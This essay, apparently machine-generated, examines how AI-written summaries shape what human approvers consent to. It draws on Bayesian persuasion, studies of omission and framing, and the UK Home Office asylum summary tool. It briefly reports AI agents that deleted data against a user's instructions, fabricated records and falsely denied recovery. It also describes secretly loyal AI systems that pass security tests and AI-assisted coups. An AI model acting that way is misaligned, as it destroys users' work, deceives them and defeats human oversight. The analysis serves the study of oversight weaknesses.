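# Who Writes the Briefing: Human Approvers and AI-Written Summaries of the Actions They Approve

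## What approvers read, and why its author matters

Many decisions in governments, armies and companies take effect only after someone other than the proposer approves them. Ministers sign warrants, commanders clear strikes, finance directors release payments, and software engineers confirm the commands that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps by running programs) propose to run. The approver seldom reads everything relevant to the decision. An assistant or a lawyer used to summarise the file in a page or two, but organisations increasingly give that job to AI systems. Whoever controls the system that writes the summary then has influence over what people approve, even where the rules require several signatures.

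### The approval chain

Suppose a city's transport department wants to reopen a bridge that it closed after a storm. The department is the requester, meaning the person, office or AI system that asks for an action. The source record is the full material that any shorter account stands for, which here is 300 pages of inspection reports, measurements and letters. In other cases it may be a case file, a transcript or the exact command that a computer will execute. A language model condenses the 300 pages into one, and the model together with its instructions is the summariser. A deputy mayor reads the page and consents or refuses, which makes her an approver, or signer. If she consents, engineers take down the barriers. This step is execution, and it opens the real bridge to traffic, whatever the page contained.

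Nothing in this chain ensures that the summariser is independent of the requester. The transport department may run the model itself. An AI agent often fills both roles, proposing a command and writing the sentence that explains it to the user.

Organisations that fear one approver's error or dishonesty require several approvers. Under threshold approval, an action needs the consent of a set number of signers, such as three out of five. The rule is meant to stop one person or a small group from acting alone. If three of five signers must consent, a thief who steals one signer's password can't approve an action with it, and a dishonest signer has to persuade two colleagues. Economists study the same arrangement in elections and call it k-voting. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) defines k-voting as a rule under which a candidate wins with at least k votes.

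The protection from requiring several signers depends on them failing independently. If they all read the same description, a bad one can mislead them all. This shared-source failure occurred in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where several signers relied on one false display.

### False statement, omission and framing

Fidelity is the degree to which a summary agrees with the source record, in what it contains and in what it leaves out. Suppose four of five inspectors recommend reopening the bridge, and the fifth, who found a growing crack, recommends against it. The sentence "All five inspectors recommend reopening" would be a false statement. A summary that lists only the four favourable recommendations is accurate in every sentence but contains an omission, because it leaves out a fact in the source record that matters to the decision. Framing is a change of emphasis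 or tone that alters a reader's judgement without a false statement, as in "After an exhaustive review, a clear majority of inspectors support reopening; one dissented over a crack."

The deputy mayor has some chance of catching the false statement from her desk, because she can look it up in one place and it may contradict something she has heard or another line on the page. Framing also leaves traces, in the adjectives and the order of the points. But she can't detect an omission by reading the summary, however carefully, because the page without the fifth inspector is word for word the page she would receive if the city had hired only four. To find out, she would have to go through the 300 pages that the summary was meant to save her from reading.

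Failures with AI agents already show more than one of these faults. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts a case, reported by Fortune, in which an investor spent days building a product with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and fabricated four thousand user records. When the investor asked whether he could get the data back, the agent that had deleted it falsely told him no.

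Huang is more interested in a subtler gap. Users consent to single operations, but harm builds up over a sequence of them, so a log might contain "forty-seven green lights" and no record of where they led. Each of the 47 prompts could describe its own command accurately and still omit the end state, which no single command produces. More accurate descriptions of individual commands would not fix this, because the approver needs a description of the whole sequence.

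Omissions can also remove the approver's own conditions. In another of Huang's cases, a user told an agent with access to her email to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

### Thirty acceptable requests, sixty approvals

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an interested party can gain from slanting a summary even when the approver knows about the slant and corrects for it perfectly. Its example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, and the numbers apply directly to requests and approvers.

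Suppose 30% of requests are acceptable. The approver cares only about deciding correctly, which means consenting to acceptable requests and refusing the rest, so she consents whenever a request is at least 50% likely to be acceptable. The author of the summaries wants her to consent every time. Without a summary, she refuses every request, because each is only 30% likely to be acceptable. With a complete and honest summary, she approves the 30 in 100 that are acceptable.

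The author's best rule lies between the two. The summariser labels every acceptable request "acceptable", and gives the same label to three in seven of the unacceptable ones. The other four in seven get the label "unacceptable". Out of 100 requests, the favourable label goes to all 30 good ones and to 3/7 × 70 = 30 bad ones. When the approver sees it, Bayes's rule gives her the probability that the request is acceptable:

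0.3 / (0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That just meets her standard, so she consents. This happens in 60 of every 100 cases. She knows the summariser's rule and that its author wants her consent, and she has made no error of reasoning.

Her own results are still poor. She decides 70 of the 100 requests correctly, approving the 30 good ones and refusing 40 of the bad ones, but she would also have been right 70 times if she had refused everything unread. All the benefit of the information therefore goes to the summary's author. A complete summary would have made her right every time.

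This strategy works because the approver can only approve or refuse. She refuses a request whether her confidence in it is 30% or 0%, so the author loses nothing by lowering her confidence, but wins an approval by raising it to 50%. The author therefore puts all the bad news in the summaries of 40 requests that she would have refused anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, an author gains when the reader would not already do what the author wants and a small change in her belief would not change her action. Most approvals meet both conditions. If the approver could instead release money in proportion to her confidence, the average release would be 30% under any rule for writing the summaries, and an author who cared only about the total would gain nothing from slanting them.

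How much the author gains depends on the approver's standard. If she requires a probability of at least t that a request is acceptable, then at least a fraction t of her approvals must be acceptable requests. Only 30 in every 100 requests are acceptable, so she can approve at most 30/t of them. Robertson reworks the example with a judge who suffers a loss from convicting an innocent defendant, which makes persuasion less effective. If that loss is twice as large as the reward for a just verdict, the judge requires a 75% probability of guilt, and convictions fall from 60 in 100 to 40. Robertson adds that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how averse the judge is to convicting the innocent. If the prosecutor assumed a 50% standard, a judge who secretly required 51% would acquit all 60 defendants.

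The best rule would be hard to detect from outside. Every refusal is correct, so an auditor who sampled only refused requests would find no errors. Each approval is defensible on its own, because the approver had an even chance of being right.

None of this requires a false statement. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor never lies; he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, then reports the results in full. A summariser's instructions can have the same effect by fixing what the page covers. Suppose that 40 of the 70 unacceptable requests have a defect in the budget and the other 30 have a defect in the legal basis. If the page always covers the budget and never mentions the legal basis, it will be accurate but look clean for 60 requests, the 30 acceptable ones and the 30 with a legal defect, which is the same effect as the three-in-seven rule.

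### What the example assumes

The approver and the author both start by estimating that 30% of requests are acceptable. The approver knows the rule. The author cannot change or suppress a result once the rule has produced it, and cannot pay or threaten the approver. The approver has no other source of information, and she approves a request if she thinks it is exactly 50% likely to be acceptable.

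The assumption about suppressed results is less restrictive than it looks. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the author may withhold results, so long as the reader knows what the author investigated and can verify whatever the author discloses. A rational reader treats a result they know is missing as bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point to institutions that in practice commit themselves to a fixed rule, such as a school with a coarse grading policy or an agency that rates hospitals by a set procedure. An AI summariser with fixed instructions resembles these institutions fairly closely, since it applies one rule, with some randomness, to every file.

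An approver may not know the rule, because she may never see the summariser's instructions. If she is rational and has to guess at them, the author still gets no more than 60 approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an author gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences, including games where the author may lie freely and games where the author must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. The limit holds only if the reader's guesses are sound. An approver who takes each label at face value will approve all 100 requests if the summariser labels them all "acceptable", and she will be right 30 times, far less often than if she had read no summaries.

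Another doubt is that the example has only two possibilities, acceptable and unacceptable, while real requests can be good or bad in ways that nobody has written down. *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist's LessWrong post with the same title as the 2011 paper, connects the model with persuasive AI. The discussion there includes the objection that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to compute an optimal rule for a ministry's summariser. It weakens the qualitative point less, because that point needs only a yes-or-no decision and an author who chooses what the reader learns.

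### When the approver can open the source record

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge, on seeing the result that favours the prosecutor, would gain from even a small amount of further information, because she is undecided and almost any of it could improve her decision. Whether it is worth seeking depends on how hard it is for her to get.

To extend the example, suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the approver, and opening the source record takes effort worth c in the same units but shows her for certain which decision is right. If she opens it, she ends up with 1 − c. If she consents based on the label alone, her expected value is the probability that the label is right. She therefore leaves the record closed only when that probability is at least 1 − c, so an author who wants to keep it closed has to make the label at least that reliable.

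| Cost of opening the record | Reliability the label needs | Approved, out of 100 | Of these, unacceptable | Right decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| 0 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The approver never opens the record in any row of the table. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, show that this holds for a much wider class of problems. The author discloses just enough that the reader does not investigate, and the threat that she might investigate hurts the author. In the journal version, Matysková and Montes (2023) find that a lower cost of information strengthens this threat. In their general model, though not in the table, the reader can end up worse off for having other sources once the author has adapted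 to them.

This makes usage logs hard to interpret. If approvers never click through to the source record, the link may be useless, or it may be the reason the summaries are good. The second explanation holds only if the author believes approvers would click if the summaries got worse. When approvers have ten minutes for 300 pages, c is large and the author has little reason to expect them to check.

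### Several approvers and one author

Adding signers does not by itself reduce the author's influence. If five approvers hold the same standard and read the same summary, they all reach 50% and consent on the same requests, so a rule requiring three or even all five to consent lets through the same 60 requests as one approver would.

The author has a harder problem when approvers have different standards. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) studies an author who needs every member of a group to agree, where members differ in how much doubt they will tolerate. When each member's evidence concerns only that member's own stake, the author's best plan is to give some members full information and others partial information, while the rest become what Bardhi and Guo call rubber-stampers. The most demanding members get high-quality evidence. A demanding approver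 can therefore get a good summary while a more lenient approver in the same group gets very little information.

Giving each signer a separate text does not help if one author writes them all. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example of a majority vote that an author is certain to win with private messages but can never win with a public one.

### Coups and the approval of several people

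The political stakes are clearest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI. They argue that a very small group, or a single person, could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, well beyond what existed when they wrote.

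The report starts from the premise that rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order, leak it or carry it out slowly. AI systems could replace those people and remove that check. One way this could happen is through open loyalty to a leader. A head of state might demand, as commander-in-chief, that military systems follow his orders, and developers under pressure might never settle what the systems should do when an order conflicts with the law. Another way is through secret loyalty. A company's chief executive could have AI systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would then pass security tests and serve the army until an order came. The report also warns that a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves, which would make hidden loyalties easier to plant and harder for others to find.

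Forethought proposes approval by several people as one of its remedies. It recommends that orders to military AI systems pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or need the approval of several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judicial veto. In an appendix, it suggests that larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers. It recommends similar rules inside AI companies. Access to models without safeguards could require permission from several parties, models could decline research with dangerous uses until several individuals had signed off, and projects that use a great deal of computing power could need even more signatures.

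The report does not discuss who writes what the approvers would read. It comes closest when it discusses advice. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and conspirators hack it so that it tells them all at once that a coup has broad support and is already a fact. The report also notes that secretly loyal systems could give misleading advice to their principal's opponents. It recommends that developers train AI systems to be truthful and not misleading, that people have access to the documents that set out how the systems they deal with should behave, and that governments buy military AI from several providers. These safeguards would all be relevant to an AI that writes summaries for approvers. But where the report discusses multi-person approval, it treats the approvers as people who know what they are approving.

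That gap is larger than it may seem when the check on an order is an official who signs it instead of a soldier who carries it out. A soldier ordered to surround a parliament can see the parliament, but an official who approves an order to a fleet of drones sees a description of the order, perhaps with a map. Her power to refuse is only as good as that description. Someone who wanted to get round a rule that three of five officials must approve might only need to control the system that writes the description, even if the drones had no secret loyalty and the officials were honest. Capturing a summariser is a much smaller task than capturing an army, and today's technology can already produce summarisers.

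## Experiments on what AI summaries leave out and how they change readers' judgement

In the prosecutor example, the author of the summaries wants something from the reader. In most experiments on AI summaries, researchers instead give a model a neutral instruction, count the faults in its output, and sometimes show the summaries to readers. These experiments measure how far summaries depart from the source record when nobody is slanting them, and an author with a stake in the reader's decision could make them depart further.

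Few studies measure both how often summaries are wrong and how often wrong summaries change decisions. These are separate quantities, because a summariser may make many mistakes about details that don't affect a decision, or a single mistake about the detail it depends on.

### The missing collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied both the faults in AI summaries and their effects on readers. They used two 25-second animated clips made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield (give way) sign in the other.

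SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the procedure most fully. The researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, with no speculation or invented facts. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and each contained between seven and 21 mistakes.

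On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the details that the researchers had classed as central. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, a Czech report on the study, the rates for ChatGPT (52.1%) and Gemini (51.1%) were similar. But all ten Gemini summaries contained a critical inaccuracy, compared with three of ChatGPT's ten. ChatGPT invented details more often, in seven summaries compared with Gemini's five. These included extra vehicles and pedestrians.

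The summaries had room to mention the collision, since they ran to about 305 words and "the car hit a pedestrian" is five. Systems of this kind commonly process video as a series of still frames, so a brief impact could fall between two of them. That explains less well why 90% of the summaries also left out the aftermath, when the pedestrian was on the ground and then stood up, because it lasted longer than the impact.

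The experiment used only two cartoon-like clips, one prompt and ten summaries per system, and Flash-Lite is a cheap, lightweight model. The 95% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often AI systems miss the main event of a video. The result does show that explicitly asking publicly available products for a factual account did not prevent such omissions. Eiger told The National, in *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026), that she worries police departments may be using such tools without rigorous testing.

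### Remembering the wrong sign

For the second half of the study, the researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 328 for the analysis. Each person watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary written with ChatGPT, one sentence at a time. The summary had the correct road sign for half of them and the wrong sign for the rest. They then answered 12 two-choice questions, which the researchers told them to answer from their memory of the video.

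Among participants who read the correct version, 83.6% identified the sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those who read the wrong version. Memory in general held up well, since 96.6% of participants correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or night.

The design copies a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, who showed people slides of a similar accident and then gave some of them false information about which sign they had seen. Misleading information harmed memory more when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the event. An approver who reads the briefing minutes before deciding receives any misleading information at the more harmful time.

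The 39-point gap is between readers of a correct summary and readers of a wrong one, so it combines the harm from the wrong text with any help from the right one. The misled group's accuracy of 44.8% on a two-option question is also hard to distinguish from guessing in a group of about 164 people. Some of them may have forgotten the sign and guessed, so the result doesn't support the conclusion in TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, an Italian report, that more than half of them had acquired a false memory. If everyone who neither remembered the sign nor adopted the summary's version guessed at random, the share who adopted it could be anything from 10% to 55%. Whether an approver has forgotten a detail or adopted a false one makes little difference, since she no longer has the correct detail in either case.

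A more serious limit is that the researchers created the errors in the misleading summaries themselves, by swapping the sentences about the sign in AI-written text. They therefore tested how readers respond to a false statement, although the most common fault in the first half of the study was omission. No participant read a summary that left out the collision. Someone who had watched the pedestrian fall would probably remember it anyway, but an approver who has never opened the source record couldn't fill the gap from memory.

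Sim and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, telling readers where the text comes from. All participants read ChatGPT's text, but some were told that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional human transcriber had. Among misled participants, 46.3% of those given the AI label answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those given the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of the AI label, but not a large one.

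Summaries had a weaker effect in an earlier experiment. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* describes how 180 people read a news article, did a short distracting task, and were then split into five groups of 36. The control group had no further contact with the material. The other groups read an AI summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, and the AI was either accurate or deliberately misleading. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones.

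The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because groups of 36 can only reveal large effects and the participants had read the article just minutes earlier. The chatbot result raises a problem for the common suggestion that approvers should question the summariser when they have doubts. If the same system answers their questions, the conversation may entrench its errors.

### Findings that grow in the summary

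Summaries of text offer a larger body of evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for conclusions that had become broader than the researchers' own, and counted three kinds of change:

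- a claim about a specific number of people becomes a claim about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the past tense, which concerns the people in the study, moves into the present tense;
- a description of what happened becomes a recommendation to do something.

Inside Higher Ed's article *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) gives an example from the paper. A finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" was summarised as an endorsement of an effective and safe treatment, though the source record contains nothing about the drug being safe in general. Of the three changes, the last, turning evidence into a recommendation, should worry an approver most, because the summariser is then starting to make the request as well as summarise it.

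Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it to avoid inaccuracies. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Avoid inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
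| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table, and across the whole set of abstracts it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Inside Higher Ed reports a suggestion that models may do something like what people do when told not to think about a pink elephant, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, an organisation that adds "be accurate" to its summariser's instructions can't assume that accuracy has improved until it has measured it.

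Changing the model or its settings helped more. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero, which makes the model's choice of words less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions.

Press reports described the ChatGPT-4o result in phrases such as "nine times as likely", but the nine is a ratio of odds, which grows faster than a ratio of frequencies. The medical abstracts contained 20 broad conclusions, and ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them contained between 65 and 80, three to four times as many.

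The study also has a human baseline, which much of this research lacks. The experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had summarised the same full articles, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. So summarising does not in itself broaden conclusions, at least when the summarisers are specialists with a professional readership.

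Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the summaries made broader claims than the original, but not whether those claims were justified, and they did not show the summaries to anyone who had a decision to make. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and organisations have since moved on to others. Sim and colleagues tested a later ChatGPT, but on video, so their figures do not replace these. The problem may persist in current models, because in Peters and Chin-Yee's data the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones.

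### Fabrications in clinical notes

Medicine has the most studies, but their results disagree more than those in other fields. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who evaluate medical summaries, cites reported rates of hallucination (content with no basis in the record) ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Part of such a spread can come from whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, and fabrications occur independently, a 20-sentence summary has a 1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 26% chance of containing at least one. One paper could therefore report a summariser as 98.5% accurate while another reports the same summariser as wrong about a quarter of the time. An approver needs the per-summary figure, because she acts on whole summaries.

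An approver also needs to know which words are wrong. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covers reports on the removal of blood clots from stroke patients, the hallucination rate was 23–25%. Nearly 45% of the hallucinations were about which side the blood vessel was on. A sentence reads just as well with "left" in place of "right". One summary also described a successful intervention as unsuccessful.

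*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that expert reviewers found both hallucinations and omissions of clinically relevant information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. The reviewers estimated that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm, but nobody observed a doctor acting on one. Such estimates are uncommon. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

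Doctors' summaries are imperfect too. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares AI-written notes with physicians' notes on a scale from 1 to 5. Physicians' notes scored higher on correctness (4.90 against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06), with a narrower gap in completeness (4.16 against 4.00). However, 8% of the completeness ratings for the AI notes were only 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes. These figures suggest that an approver who went back to human summarisers would still face omissions, but would see fewer very incomplete summaries.

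### Framing and the decision to buy

The research on framing comes closest to measuring an actual choice. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 media interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A further model, GPT-4o-mini, then classed each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change score is the share of summaries whose class differs from that of the original:

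φ = (summaries in a different class from their source) / (all summaries)

The average was 21.86%, and the figure ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the material. Complete reversals between praise and criticism were rare, at about 2% or less in each direction. In the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The four models, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, are all old now, and a program that only sorts text as positive, neutral or negative will miss subtler framing.

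Alessa and colleagues also compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source. About 6% of the summaries were markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. This gives a requester who writes the source record a little influence over the summary even when somebody else controls the summariser, since an inconvenient fact is slightly more likely to be left out if it appears on page 150 than on page 1.

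A later version of the study added human readers. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, against 52.3% for those who read the original reviews. The article's headline also mentions a hallucination rate of 60%. The earlier version had a similar figure, 57%, but it came from a separate test in which models had to judge whether news from after their training was true, not from summaries.

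The 31-point difference is large, but it applies only to positive summaries. In the first version's Amazon data, just under 4 of every 100 summaries gave a positive account of a neutral or negative review. If the full 31 points applied to those four and nothing else changed, accidental framing would add about one purchase per 100 readers, and the more frequent shift from positive to neutral might cancel it out. An author who instructed the summariser to put every product in a good light could gain as many as 31 purchases per 100 readers. The calculation is rough, since the two versions used different sets of models and readers stated only an intention to buy. Still, it suggests why a low measured rate of framing errors is little reassurance when the requester runs the summariser, since the rate covers only accidental framing and a requester can deliberately slant every summary.

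### Less knowledge, the same support

Summaries can also leave readers less informed without measurably changing their judgement. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read either a news article about a policy or a version of it that AI systems had passed from one to another 100 times. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly (the paper's table gives 87%), compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. The relayed version kept the headline facts but lost supporting details and attributions. Yet support for the policy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.134).

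The lost details evidently were not what people based their opinion on, which is reassuring on one reading. It is less reassuring for a system of approvals, which depends on approvers noticing when the supporting facts are bad. These readers had lost most of the supporting facts and could sense that the text was thin, rating the sufficiency of their information at 2.86 out of 7, yet they were about as favourable to the project as before. A relay of 100 steps is extreme, but organisations build shorter ones whenever one AI agent summarises another agent's summary.

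Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* covers seven experiments by researchers at Wharton and New Mexico State, on subjects such as gardening and health. In some of them, participants received the same facts either as an AI digest or as links to sources. Those who used AI spent less time with sources, and the advice they then wrote was shorter, contained fewer facts, and was more similar across participants. If digests make readers think more alike, five people who must all approve an action bring fewer than five independent views to it, even when the digest contains no errors.

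Readers generally don't go back to the source, either. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on the links below it.

### From paid volunteers to signers

No one in these experiments was approving a real action. Most of the readers whose judgement researchers measured were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and the clinicians in the medical studies rated summaries but did not use them to treat patients. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the team behind the crash study wants to study police video and decisions with real consequences next. The UK Home Office's tests of asylum interview summaries and an interface study of approval screens for AI agents come closer to real approvals.

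Trained officials might well do better than the volunteers. An experienced engineer would wonder why anyone had written 300 words about an uneventful junction, and a judge who expects an appeal has a reason to open the file. But the volunteers had seen the event themselves, and the software made them read the summary one sentence at a time. An official with 40 requests to clear in a morning has seen none of the events and will probably skim.

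The largest gap in this research is the lack of tests with several signers, since every participant answered alone. The crash study's figures allow a rough estimate of what a group would do. Suppose that five people vote on which sign was at the junction, the majority decides, and their mistakes are independent apart from the influence of what they read. If all five read the accurate summary, each is wrong 16.4% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. If all five read the misleading summary, each is wrong 55.2% of the time and the majority about 60% of the time, slightly worse than one person deciding alone. Colleagues who talk to one another might catch the mistake, or might reassure one another that they all remember the same sign.

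## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who receives asylum in the UK. Since April 2026 all its asylum caseworkers have had AI-written summaries of claimants' interviews, so officials making real decisions now read the kind of text that the experiments gave to volunteers. The roles differ from those in the bridge example. The requester is the claimant, and the approver is a caseworker, whom the Home Office calls a decision-maker. The Home Office runs the summariser, and the claimant never sees the summaries.

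### From transcript to summary

An asylum claim often rests mainly on the claimant's interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript for the decision-maker. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the aim is to reduce reading and help officials understand a case, or return to one, more quickly. The tool works from the transcript, so the summary does not draw on medical reports or letters that the claimant submits separately. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, uses the department's policy notes to answer caseworkers' questions about claimants' home countries.

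The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's cloud service. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, drew on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and responses to freedom-of-information requests.

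The tool writes new text instead of extracting passages from the transcript. Johari (2026), on a University of London blog, stresses that it reconstructs the claimant's account without attribution and without marking where it departs from the original. A decision-maker who reads in a summary that a claimant fled after threats can't tell from it who made the threats, how often the claimant mentioned them or in what words. Those details matter because officials judge an account's credibility partly by its consistency. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the risk of misinterpretation grows when the claimant's first language is not English.

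The Home Office developed the tool itself, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, but it has refused to release the prompts that tell the model what to cover. The prompts could leave something out, like the instructions in the earlier example that never covered the legal basis. Suppose they told the model to summarise what the claimant had fled, but not why moving to another part of the country would be unsafe. Every summary would then lack the claimant's answer to a common ground for refusing asylum, that they could live safely elsewhere in their country. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the real prompts have such a gap.

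Little detail is available from other sources either. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over official information, decided that the Home Office could withhold material about the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The department has disclosed its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), published in his newsletter Slow AI, points out that neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office replied that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

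### The pilot removed the faulty summaries

The Home Office tested the tool in 2024 in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. For eight weeks in May and June, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. For another eight weeks in September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged their own cases, 334 in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32%, which implies about 72 minutes per case without the summary and 49 with it.

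Users liked the tool, with reservations. In a survey after the first phase, 77% of the 26 respondents felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to go on using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Open Rights Group and Johari both cite another 23% figure from this survey, which is the share who were not fully confident in the summaries, or six people. After the second phase, only six of the 45 users replied, and the Home Office left their answers out.

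Some interviewees complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. The policy search tool did give references, and only 5% of its survey respondents lacked confidence in its accuracy. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, so the gap is only weak evidence that references help.

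In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker used it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way.

The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions with Calibre, its quality-assurance system, and found that a similar proportion were sound in both groups. Reviewers did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. But specialists had already checked every summary behind those decisions and removed those they noticed were missing part of the claim, so the pilot provides no evidence about how decision-makers handle such summaries.

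Leaving the faulty summaries in would probably not have produced a clear answer either. The evaluation does not give the size of the sample of decisions. If assessors had checked all 429 logged cases and about 80% of decisions normally pass, the gap between the groups would have to reach roughly nine percentage points to stand out from chance. If 9% of summaries were faulty and every one led to a bad decision, the gap would be at most nine points. More realistically, some decision-makers would catch the fault and some faults wouldn't matter, so the gap would be too small to detect.

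The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since the misled participants in the crash study believed they were answering from their own memory. The 23-minute saving has a similar weakness, because it comes from participants' own logs. It also counts only decision-makers' time and does not subtract the time specialists spent checking the summaries.

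The Home Office listed most of these limits. It warned that the pilots were small and the units unrepresentative, and it recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. In its summary of findings, it wrote cautiously that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but in its conclusion it wrote that the case summarisation tool "did not impact on decision quality".

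### 203 checks after the rollout

When the Home Office extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, it stopped checking every summary and began checking a sample. It released the results in response to a freedom-of-information request on WhatDoTheyKnow titled "Post deployment quality assurance" (FOI2026 10371). Illingworth reports that specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

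| | 2024 pilot | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for getting one's bearings, or a low score for consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

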